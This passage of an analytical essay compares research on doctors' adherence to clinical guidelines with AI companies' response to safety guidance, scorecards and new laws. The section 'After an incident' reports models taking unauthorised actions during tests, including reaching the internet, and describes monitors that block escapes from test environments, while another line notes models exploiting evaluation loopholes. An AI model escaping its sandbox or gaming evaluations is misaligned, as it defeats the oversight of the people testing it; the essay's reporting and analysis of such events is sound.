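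The control groups also differ. Nearly all the trials of printed materials compared them with nothing, whereas in trials of visits the control doctors often already have the guideline. *From hypertension control to global cardiovascular risk management*, a trial of training for family doctors, posted a 17-page manual and 50 copies of a risk table to every doctor, including those in the control group, because the researchers thought a costly programme should have to beat a cheap one. If a letter alone gains 4 points and a letter with a visit gains 9, a trial that sends everyone the letter would measure a gain of 5 points, while a trial with an untreated control group would measure 9.

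Combining figures from different trials can mislead, as Flodgren and colleagues' results show. Opinion leaders alone gained a median of 9.15 points over no intervention, but 13.8 points over another single measure. Subtracting one figure from the other would imply that the other measures left care almost 5 points worse than doing nothing. The gap probably arises because the two figures come from different trials, and the second seems to rest on only two results.

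The behaviours also differ. Choosing one drug over another is easier than persuading a patient to have a colonoscopy. Researchers may also save their more expensive measures for problems that letters have already failed to solve, as in Ontario, which would make those measures look weaker than they are. But doctors who volunteer for a visit may be keener to change than those who are simply sent a leaflet, which would make visits look more effective than they are.

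### Trials against ordinary publication

These problems mostly disappear when researchers randomly assign similar doctors to get either published guidelines alone or guidelines plus another measure. *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination* (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2018) did this with 239 family doctors in 38 practices around Lisbon. All could read three national prescribing guidelines on a government website. Doctors in half the practices were also due to receive three visits of 15 to 20 minutes, one about each guideline.

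The first guideline recommended omeprazole over other acid-reducing drugs of its class, because it worked as well and cost less. The second advised against routine use of COX-2 inhibitors, which are anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the third against long-term use of clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. The visitors completed 322 of the 360 planned visits and nearly always delivered the full content.

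Eighteen months later, omeprazole made up 46.3% of prescriptions in its class among the visited doctors and 47.2% among the others. COX-2 inhibitors made up 12.1% and 13.1% of anti-inflammatory prescriptions. Neither difference was significant, and the visits saved no money on drugs. The confidence intervals include gains of up to about 3 percentage points for omeprazole and 4 for COX-2 inhibitors, so the trial can't exclude a small benefit, but a gain of 5 points or more is unlikely in these practices.

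The visits may have had an effect that faded. After six months, COX-2 inhibitors made up 11.6% of anti-inflammatories in the visited group and 15.7% in the other. Part of that gap existed before the visits, and the rest could be chance, but a short-lived effect would fit the pattern suggested by the letters in British Columbia.

Pinto and colleagues suspect that their volunteers had little room to improve. The researchers had met coordinators representing 233 practices, but 193 of these practices stopped replying, declined, or could not find four willing doctors. The doctors who joined already followed the guidelines more closely when prescribing than other doctors in the region.

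The comparison group also received more than published guidelines. Portuguese doctors are supposed to follow these guidelines, the prescribing software displays them, and health authorities monitor prescribing. By my count, 221 of the 239 doctors worked in the type of practice that can earn performance pay. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding visits to a duty, monitoring and, for many doctors, a financial incentive. Omeprazole's share still stayed below half in both groups, so a formal duty evidently doesn't guarantee adherence, although the share might have been even lower without one.

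A larger package did somewhat better in Norway. Fretheim, Oxman and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Prescribing in Primary Care (RaPP)*, randomised 146 practices to passive dissemination of guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol or to a tailored programme that included a visit, feedback and computerised reminders. Leong and colleagues report that the programme significantly increased prescribing of thiazides, the drugs that the Ontario postcards had failed to promote, but made no significant difference to any other outcome. Changing the first drug they prescribed was probably the simplest change for doctors to make.

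Direct comparisons between active measures are rarer. Cochrane found eight trials that compared outreach visits with another measure, usually feedback, and visits appeared slightly better. Oxman and colleagues cite an older trial in which printed materials changed test ordering as much as feedback did. Pinto and colleagues cite other trials in which visits beat passive dissemination, so their own result supports testing a programme locally before expanding it, rather than giving up on visits everywhere.

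### Does it help to combine measures?

Researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether combining several measures, each with a small average effect, works better than using one. A 2001 overview of reviews led by Grimshaw concluded that combined measures were more likely to work than single ones. In 2004, Grimshaw and colleagues compared the trials themselves and found no relationship between the number of components and the size of the improvement.

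The 2025 review of feedback gives new support to combining measures, since trials with more added measures had larger gains. *‘It depends’* is less conclusive. Its two predecessors had favoured combinations, but the 20 of its 32 new reviews that covered more than one type of measure disagreed with one another. For example, a review of physiotherapists and similar professionals favoured combinations, while one on children's health care found that single measures might do as well or better. The authors still think combinations are more likely to succeed, but are much less confident than before.

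The newer feedback evidence deserves more weight than the 2004 result. Grimshaw and colleagues planned to analyse each component's effect statistically but could not, because the packages were too varied. Although 73% of their comparisons tested a package, no combination appeared more than 11 times. Ivers and colleagues had far more trials and could adjust for how well doctors were doing at the start. But nobody randomly assigned the number of components, and a team with money for five measures may also have better managers, better data and more time.

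Counting components is a crude test in any case, because two measures may address the same barrier. In the invented example from the discussion of barriers, a mailing that informed every doctor raised adherence from 43% to 48%. Adding a lecture with the same news would leave the gain at 5 percentage points. Adding instead a reminder that got doctors who had adopted the guideline to follow it in 95% of eligible cases, rather than 80%, would bring adherence to 57%, a gain of 14 points.

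A trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, which Ivers and Foy describe, suggests that how people deliver a package also matters. Staff in both groups got guidelines, training, practical aids such as dosing charts, and feedback. One group got written feedback and training by lecture. The other got feedback face to face, and local facilitators and supervisors helped staff solve problems. After 18 months, 67.2% of severely dehydrated children in the second group had adequate prescriptions for fluids, compared with 40.6% in the first. For the recommended first dose of quinine, a malaria drug, the figures were 91.9% and 66.7%. With only eight hospitals, the true differences could be much smaller. But because both groups had feedback, a reviewer who only listed the components would have missed much of what separated them.

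More components can also mean more demands on staff. A review of stroke rehabilitation in *‘It depends’* found that programmes worked better when they required fewer changes at a time. Feedback programmes seem to be moving in the opposite direction. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions* examined 104 programmes that helped clinicians use feedback, and found that the median programme had three added strategies and that the number rose over time.

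When Grimshaw and colleagues interviewed people who put guidelines into use in Britain, few reported having a budget for this work. Most said that sending out educational materials and holding short lunchtime meetings were generally the only methods feasible with the resources they had.

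## How have AI developers responded to published safety guidance?

AI companies do some of what published safety guidance recommends, and the average company could show that it had done about half of what it promised the White House in 2023. It is much harder to tell whether the guidance or the promises caused companies to act. Nobody seems to have sent guidance to some AI companies and withheld it from others, so there is no figure comparable to Cochrane's 4 percentage points. Researchers have mostly scored companies' public documents against a list of desirable practices. Companies made some of the most specific changes in practice after discovering problems with their own models' behavior.

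### A synthesis without recommendations

An AI safety synthesis gathers and weighs the evidence on AI risks and safeguards for people who must act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the known safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report is intended for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. A United Nations panel also published a preliminary assessment for governments in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

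Bengio and colleagues' report resembles a medical systematic review without an accompanying clinical guideline. It has no equivalent of recommendation 12.4 on eye examinations, so researchers can't calculate adherence. A developer could agree with the whole report and still have nothing definite to do. Lack of awareness is also an unlikely barrier at the largest companies, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed a draft.

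Bengio and colleagues write that it is still unclear how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what obstacles they face. If researchers don't know this about commitments that companies signed, they are unlikely to have measured the effect of a document that contains no requests for companies. The signed commitments are the best place to look for evidence, because they at least set out what a company should do.

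### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement.

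Companies did best on items that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such content and mostly got full marks automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%.

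The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company that scores zero in the text and full marks in the table of results.

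Either figure may understate actual security. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them. The records of suspected child abuse raised the same problem.

The scores also have no baseline, so they don't show how much companies changed after signing. The average company scored 53%, or 16 of 30 items. The commitments would have raised its score by 7 percentage points if it already did 14 of those items before it signed, and by 53 points if it did none of them.

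The gain may have been small. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about a promise six months after making it, which would help show whether they had changed anything.

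### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to any it finds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

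This promise is much easier to check than the White House item "protect children". When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept it. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

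Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks of 12 companies, including ten of the original 16. Of the other six, IBM summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining four are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a group that tests AI models. Mistral and Zhipu still had no full framework in June 2026.

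The dates suggest that a public promise with a deadline got some companies to write a safety framework, but legislators in Europe and California were preparing to require such frameworks at about the same time, which could also explain it. Scorecards may have added to the pressure. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, rated companies' policies against UK government guidance, it marked one company down because its policy on the risks of future models was still in preparation.

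*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the commitments in the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from leaving out steps that at least one competitor has committed to.

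Many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, much as recommendation 12.5 leaves doctors free to choose how often to examine a patient's eyes. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored nothing for involving internal auditors. The companies never promised to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, so the 18% isn't a rate of broken promises. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what the documents state, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

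Some companies have acted on their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. This is roughly what the frameworks call for. But the companies ran or commissioned most of the tests and interpreted the results themselves, so this evidence has the same weakness as doctors' reports of their own adherence to guidelines.

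Promises to stop work have held up less well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes came just as models were becoming more capable and a pause was more likely to be needed, though a company may have sound reasons to revise its policy on such a fast-changing technology.

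### Do companies improve when someone scores them?

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The scores ran from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. No company got an overall grade above C+.

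Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, from December 2025, one got a higher grade, three got the same grade and four got a lower one. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little, since it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, which, given the grade boundaries, means they lost at least 0.35 and 0.53 points respectively.

Even these larger falls may not mean the companies became less careful. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered it. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Over a longer period, the top grade has barely moved. In the first edition, from 2024, Anthropic led with a C and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *Future of Life Institute AI Company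 Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. Meta now has a D+.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence that scoring can change what companies do. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), researchers scored ten companies in 2023 on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their data, models and users, and the average was 37. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, then spent several months discussing the answers with company staff. The average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was scored in both years published some.

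The index almost certainly caused those disclosures, because companies made them in reports that they wrote for it. But the index was an active measure. The researchers scored each company, told it its own and its competitors' scores, and followed up in person, much as in audit and feedback with a visit. The 16.6 points also overstate the change compared with a medical trial, because companies filled in the form on which they were about to be marked. Some points for openness came from disclosing that a company did not use human labour to create training data, which required no change in practice.

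In 2025 the average score fell to 41, with xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14 and IBM at 95. The researchers had replaced many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Adding companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, but harder indicators might. Mistral lost 37 points, but this time it sent no report, so the researchers collected its information themselves.

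In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training. In 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was far higher than in 2023, so the scoring does not explain every step backwards. As with the letters in British Columbia, the effect of a single round of attention may fade.

Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. This is a guess based on the pattern of scores, but it would also explain why the threat of a low rank led companies to submit forms but not to disclose their training data.

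| Scorecard | Companies | Items | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | 16 | 30 | 13% | 83% | 53% |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | 12 | 65 | 8% | 34% | 18% (median) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 9 | 37 | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.27 |
| Transparency index, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | 13 | 100 | 14 | 95 | 41 |

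These scores depend heavily on the list of items. Anthropic satisfied 80% of the White House items, scored 34% for its safety framework, and was in a group that averaged 36 out of 100 for transparency. Measured adherence to mental health guidelines similarly depended on the method. All four scorecards also rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose, so a careful but secretive company scores badly, and a company can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does.

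The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reports that its expert graders saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. The graders may well be right, but they had little access to those practices. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

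The closest study in computing to a mailing trial predates today's AI models and tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that involved an ethical choice, and told some of them to consider the code when answering. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from the control group's.

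This design isolates the effect of the guidance, which none of the scorecards can do. It also removes most of the barriers that doctors complain about, because participants had the code in front of them, had time to think and lost nothing by choosing well. Given the Ontario obstetricians' answers about hypothetical patients, one might expect guidance to work better in hypothetical cases than at work.

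However, the experiment was too small to exclude a modest effect. If the 168 participants were split evenly and half of them would have made the ethical choice anyway, the margin of error for one yes-or-no scenario would be about 15 percentage points. Combining 11 scenarios narrows that margin, but the experiment could still have missed a gain of 4 points. The code also lists general principles that many participants may already have shared. A specific instruction, such as to cut off a model's internet access during a test, might have more effect.

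### What gets in the way?

Researchers know much less about the obstacles to following guidance in AI companies than in medicine, where Cabana and colleagues had 120 surveys to draw on by 1998. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. That finding doesn't show whether staff disagree with the guidance, lack the time to follow it or lose the argument to colleagues who want to launch a product.

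Most explanations for the shortfall come from outsiders or from companies' public statements. Wang and colleagues blame some of it on vague wording. They also point out that the White House asked some companies to protect model weights even though most of them don't develop models. Bengio and colleagues cite an argument that developers' incentives don't favour thorough risk assessment. Companies that have weakened their promises to pause cite their competitors as a reason.

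Competition is a plausible obstacle, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. But similar explanations from doctors were a poor guide to what they did. Researchers could test the companies' explanation by checking whether companies are better at keeping promises that competition barely affects. Helping citizens understand AI would hardly put a company behind its rivals, yet no company earned the point for it in the White House scores. This suggests that competition isn't the only obstacle, although the researchers' standard for such a broad item may have been too strict.

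### After an incident

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned that its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. The company had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, and in one case a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. These details come from Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

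By the end of August, Anthropic had paused some training and built a system that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The system blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also searched its recent test records for similar cases and found faulty settings that models had used, but no resulting break-in to outside systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also tightened access to its systems and cut off most outbound internet traffic. It also reports that OpenAI, which had problems of its own, introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

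Anthropic could have acted on earlier warnings. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and Anthropic was among the companies that reviewed their draft. But Bengio's group was mainly concerned that dangerous abilities might go undetected, and it didn't advise anyone to disconnect tests from the internet. Anthropic learned from the incident records which of its own systems had failed and how, much as a doctor learns her own patients' results from a chart review.

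The new controls also don't depend on anyone's memory or intentions. A system that blocks an action as a model attempts it is like the referral form doctors had to complete before ordering a scan. The system would stop the task even if the staff running the test had never read a safety report.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that incidents reliably change what companies do. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the summer's discoveries. The incidents also drew attention from the press and a government institute, and a company might respond to that pressure even if it wasn't worried by its own records. And the public hears mostly about incidents that a company has investigated and disclosed. If a company ignored nine similar failures and acted on the tenth, outsiders might know only about the tenth.

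## Does the medical evidence carry over to AI developers?

There is little direct evidence on AI companies, so the expectation that published safety guidance will barely change them rests mainly on the medical research. That research gives good reason to doubt that a report alone will get a company to take a costly precaution. But it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, and it has little bearing on precautions that also improve the product. Governments have begun to give some published guidance legal force, so a synthesis may achieve more through them than by persuading developers directly.

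### The argument in steps

The argument depends on the idea of a lever, meaning a force beyond information that makes adoption more likely, such as a law, an audit, a payment, the threat of a lawsuit or a condition in a contract. It goes like this:

1. Passive dissemination changes what clinicians do only a little.
2. It fails because clinicians have competing demands, old habits and incentives that pull the other way, and they seldom see their own results.
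3. AI developers face the same obstacles.
4. So AI safety syntheses published without levers will change what developers do only a little.

Cochrane's median of 4 points and the precise null results in Ontario support well the claim that passive dissemination changes clinicians' behavior little on average. But spironolactone spread quickly in Ontario with almost nothing to promote it except a trial, and the British Columbia letters changed prescribing for at least three months. Any conclusion about AI developers can therefore describe only what usually happens.

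The evidence that passive dissemination usually fails is stronger than the evidence about why it fails. Researchers have found signs of all four obstacles, but removing one has usually brought only a modest gain. Feedback, for example, raised adherence by a median of 2.7 points, and the gain should have been much larger if doctors departed from guidelines mainly because they never saw their own results. Perhaps several obstacles hold back the same doctor, so removing one achieves little. Uncertainty about the cause weakens any argument that AI developers will respond the same way because they face the same obstacles.

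Whether AI developers face the same obstacles as doctors is mostly a matter of judgement. Staff preparing a new model for release certainly have other work to do. Habit probably matters less than in medicine, because companies that release models every few months keep changing how they work. Incentives to skip costly precautions are, if anything, stronger. Feedback is harder to compare. A developer's systems can record what a model does in far more detail than a patient's chart records what a doctor does. But some of the outcomes that worry people most, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon, are very rare or have never happened, so a company can't tell from its records whether its precautions prevent them.

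The argument is stronger without the list of obstacles, because it then doesn't require developers to resemble doctors in their habits or workload. Telling people something they already know and accept is unlikely to change what they do. Ontario's eye-screening mailing contained almost nothing new for doctors who already intended to refer their patients, and the same may be true of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the large companies that reviewed its draft. The argument still assumes that those companies accept what they read, which reviewing a draft doesn't prove.

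### Where developers may be easier to move

AI safety guidance has to reach far fewer decision-makers than clinical guidelines do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models. A health ministry has to reach thousands of doctors, each of whom must then remember the advice when a relevant patient comes in. An AI company can change its release process for all its staff with a single decision. This is more like a hospital changing its referral form than like a doctor opening a letter, which is mostly what the trials of printed materials tested.

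With so few companies, there is also less reason to rely on passive dissemination. Health systems post guidelines because it costs much less than visiting 10,000 doctors. The people who write a safety synthesis could visit all five labs for the price of plane tickets.

Developers also employ many of the researchers whose work the syntheses summarise. People may be readier to act on research they helped produce, as perhaps happened with ramipril in Canada, where Canadians had run the trial. But a researcher who writes a paper on dangerous capabilities doesn't usually decide when a model goes on sale. And a synthesis adds less if the company had the findings before it came out. So employing these researchers may lead companies to adopt more safety practices without making publishing syntheses any more effective.

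The most important exception is safety work that also improves the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, working partly for safety reasons, trained a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. This helps when nobody can write the goal as a formula. The method later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and developers across the industry adopted it without being legally required to.

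The argument should therefore cover only precautions that cost a company more than they earn it. Many precautions still qualify, including long tests before release, limits on what a model may do, and decisions not to release a model at all.

### Where they may be harder to move

A doctor who refers a patient for an eye examination loses a few minutes, but she doesn't lose patients to doctors who skip the referral, whereas a company that holds back a model for an extra month of testing may lose customers to a rival that didn't. The doctor may also have to face a patient who has gone blind if she skips the referral, while a company that skips a test keeps the savings and the public bears most of the risk. Bad publicity and lawsuits shift some of that risk back to the company, but probably not all of it.

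There is also less evidence behind AI safety guidance than behind clinical guidelines. The recommendation on eye examinations rests partly on a trial of laser therapy, but nobody has comparable figures showing that companies with a good safety framework cause fewer disasters. An executive can therefore reasonably disagree with a recommendation, and disagreement was the barrier most closely linked to low adherence in the Dutch eczema survey. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. A finding about how to test one generation of models may not hold for the next, which could be released before the next yearly report.

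There is no agreed way to measure adherence to AI safety guidance, which is partly why scorecards disagree so much about the same company. Without one, a company that ignores a recommendation can plausibly say that it followed it in its own way. The problem affects audits and regulation as well as published guidance, because auditors and regulators also need something definite to check.

### Four points and five companies

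Cochrane's 4-point gain is measured across a very large number of decisions, and each extra patient who gets the treatment stands to benefit regardless of what happens to the others. With five companies that each either adopt a practice or don't, the adoption rate can only change in steps of 20 points, so a 4-point gain is impossible.

One could instead treat the 4 points as a change in probability. If a report raises each of the five companies' chance of adopting a precaution from 50% to 54%, and they decide independently, the expected number of adopters rises from 2.5 to 2.7, and the chance that all five adopt it rises from about 3% to about 5%. No one could confirm such a change, because researchers would need about 2,400 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

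In practice the companies don't decide independently, since each watches what its rivals do. If one adopts a practice and the other four follow, a researcher has seen something closer to one event than to five. The clustering correction from the Ontario trials can account for this. If the correlation between the five companies' decisions is 0.5, the correction divides the number of companies by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the five provide about as much information as 1.7 independent companies.

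An average also doesn't show which company isn't following the guidance. If four of the five companies protect their model weights well, a thief can still steal from the fifth. Getting the least careful company to act therefore reduces such a risk far more than a small improvement at every company. In medicine, by contrast, one doctor's lapse rarely cancels the benefit to another doctor's patients.

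Percentage points make more sense within a single company, where adherence could be the share of model releases that came after a full safety test. But if a company has ten releases a year, each one accounts for 10 points of its annual adherence rate.

### AI counterparts of the medical measures

Most measures that help doctors follow guidelines have counterparts at AI companies, but hardly any evidence shows that these counterparts work.

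| In medicine | At an AI company | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | Outside audits and published scores | Scoring increased disclosure; outside audits are only beginning |
| Local opinion leaders | Respected staff who argue for a practice | A bill in Congress, but no measured change at a company |
| Reminders | Release tools that block a launch until a test is on record | Similar controls exist, without a comparison group |
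| Educational outreach | Meetings between regulators and developers | Meetings have taken place, without measured results |
| Payment | Purchasing conditions and insurance premiums | Proposals and little else |

Outside audits may soon provide some evidence. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls, by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

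The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor could arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. If each auditor then checks a company against that company's own standards, nobody will be able to compare the six companies. In medicine, feedback worked better when it compared doctors with top performers. However, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance, so the results would reach people with the authority to act on them.

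The case of respected staff is harder to judge. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the statement. The bill would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors.

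Legislators responded quickly, if the statement really prompted the bill. But opinion leaders in the medical trials tried to influence their own colleagues, whereas the signatories were addressing a government, and some of them already run the companies concerned. A closer counterpart would be a respected engineer who persuades other teams in her company to run a test they had been skipping.

Checks built into release tools look the most promising because, like the controls Anthropic added after its incidents in 2026, they work even when staff are busy or forgetful. They can get staff to follow a policy consistently if the company wants it, but a company that doesn't want the policy can choose not to install them.

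A government could give developers a reason to follow safety guidance by refusing to buy models that have not passed an independent assessment, much as a payment scheme rewards doctors for meeting a target. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a blueprint with this kind of requirement and concluded that it would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Insurers could similarly charge less to companies that take certain precautions. But to set the discount, they need to know how much each precaution reduces losses, and they have almost no data on losses from catastrophic accidents.

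### The laws in December 2026

The European Union has the widest powers of any government with a frontier AI law in force. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of those models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. During that time, its AI Office gathered information and held technical meetings with the companies about improving their practices. This was rather like educational outreach to doctors, except that enforcement was due to follow.

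The deadline passed on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that these companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

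California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Under the law, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and implement a safety framework for its most capable models. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of those models, and it may not punish staff who report serious dangers. An earlier draft would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

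The penalties are small next to Europe's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish the framework, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. Steptoe adds that a company could lose the goodwill of its users, which might well cost it more.

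New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company can't avoid it by having its offices elsewhere. When Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and amendments have since brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator will have broad authority to make and enforce rules. New York could therefore become stricter than California without passing another law.

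Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

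- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with a Republican among its three backers, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
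- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Some developers want rules of this kind. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. That support is to be expected if competition is a real obstacle, because a company loses less by taking a precaution when its rivals must take it too. But the July version of the bill would also have overridden some state laws, which would give a developer a less public-spirited reason to support it.

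It is too early to say how much any of these laws changes what companies do. The Portuguese doctors often departed from their prescribing guidelines even though they had a formal duty to follow them and were monitored. Enforcement should be easier with five companies than with thousands of doctors, if the regulator can tell whether a company has complied.

### How a synthesis can work through the law

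A synthesis can influence a company that never reads it if a law, audit or contract turns its findings into a requirement. In medicine, for example, a federal payment programme scores American doctors on eye examinations for patients with diabetes, so a doctor can have a financial reason to refer patients even if she has never read the guideline.

SB 53 leaves room for the same process. A company's framework must describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The digest doesn't list those practices, so someone has to work out what they are, and a credible synthesis is an obvious place to look. Steptoe reads the law as requiring a company that falls short of such standards to report publicly how it falls short. The EU takes a similar approach. The Act imposes a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, and the code of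 practice gives more detail.

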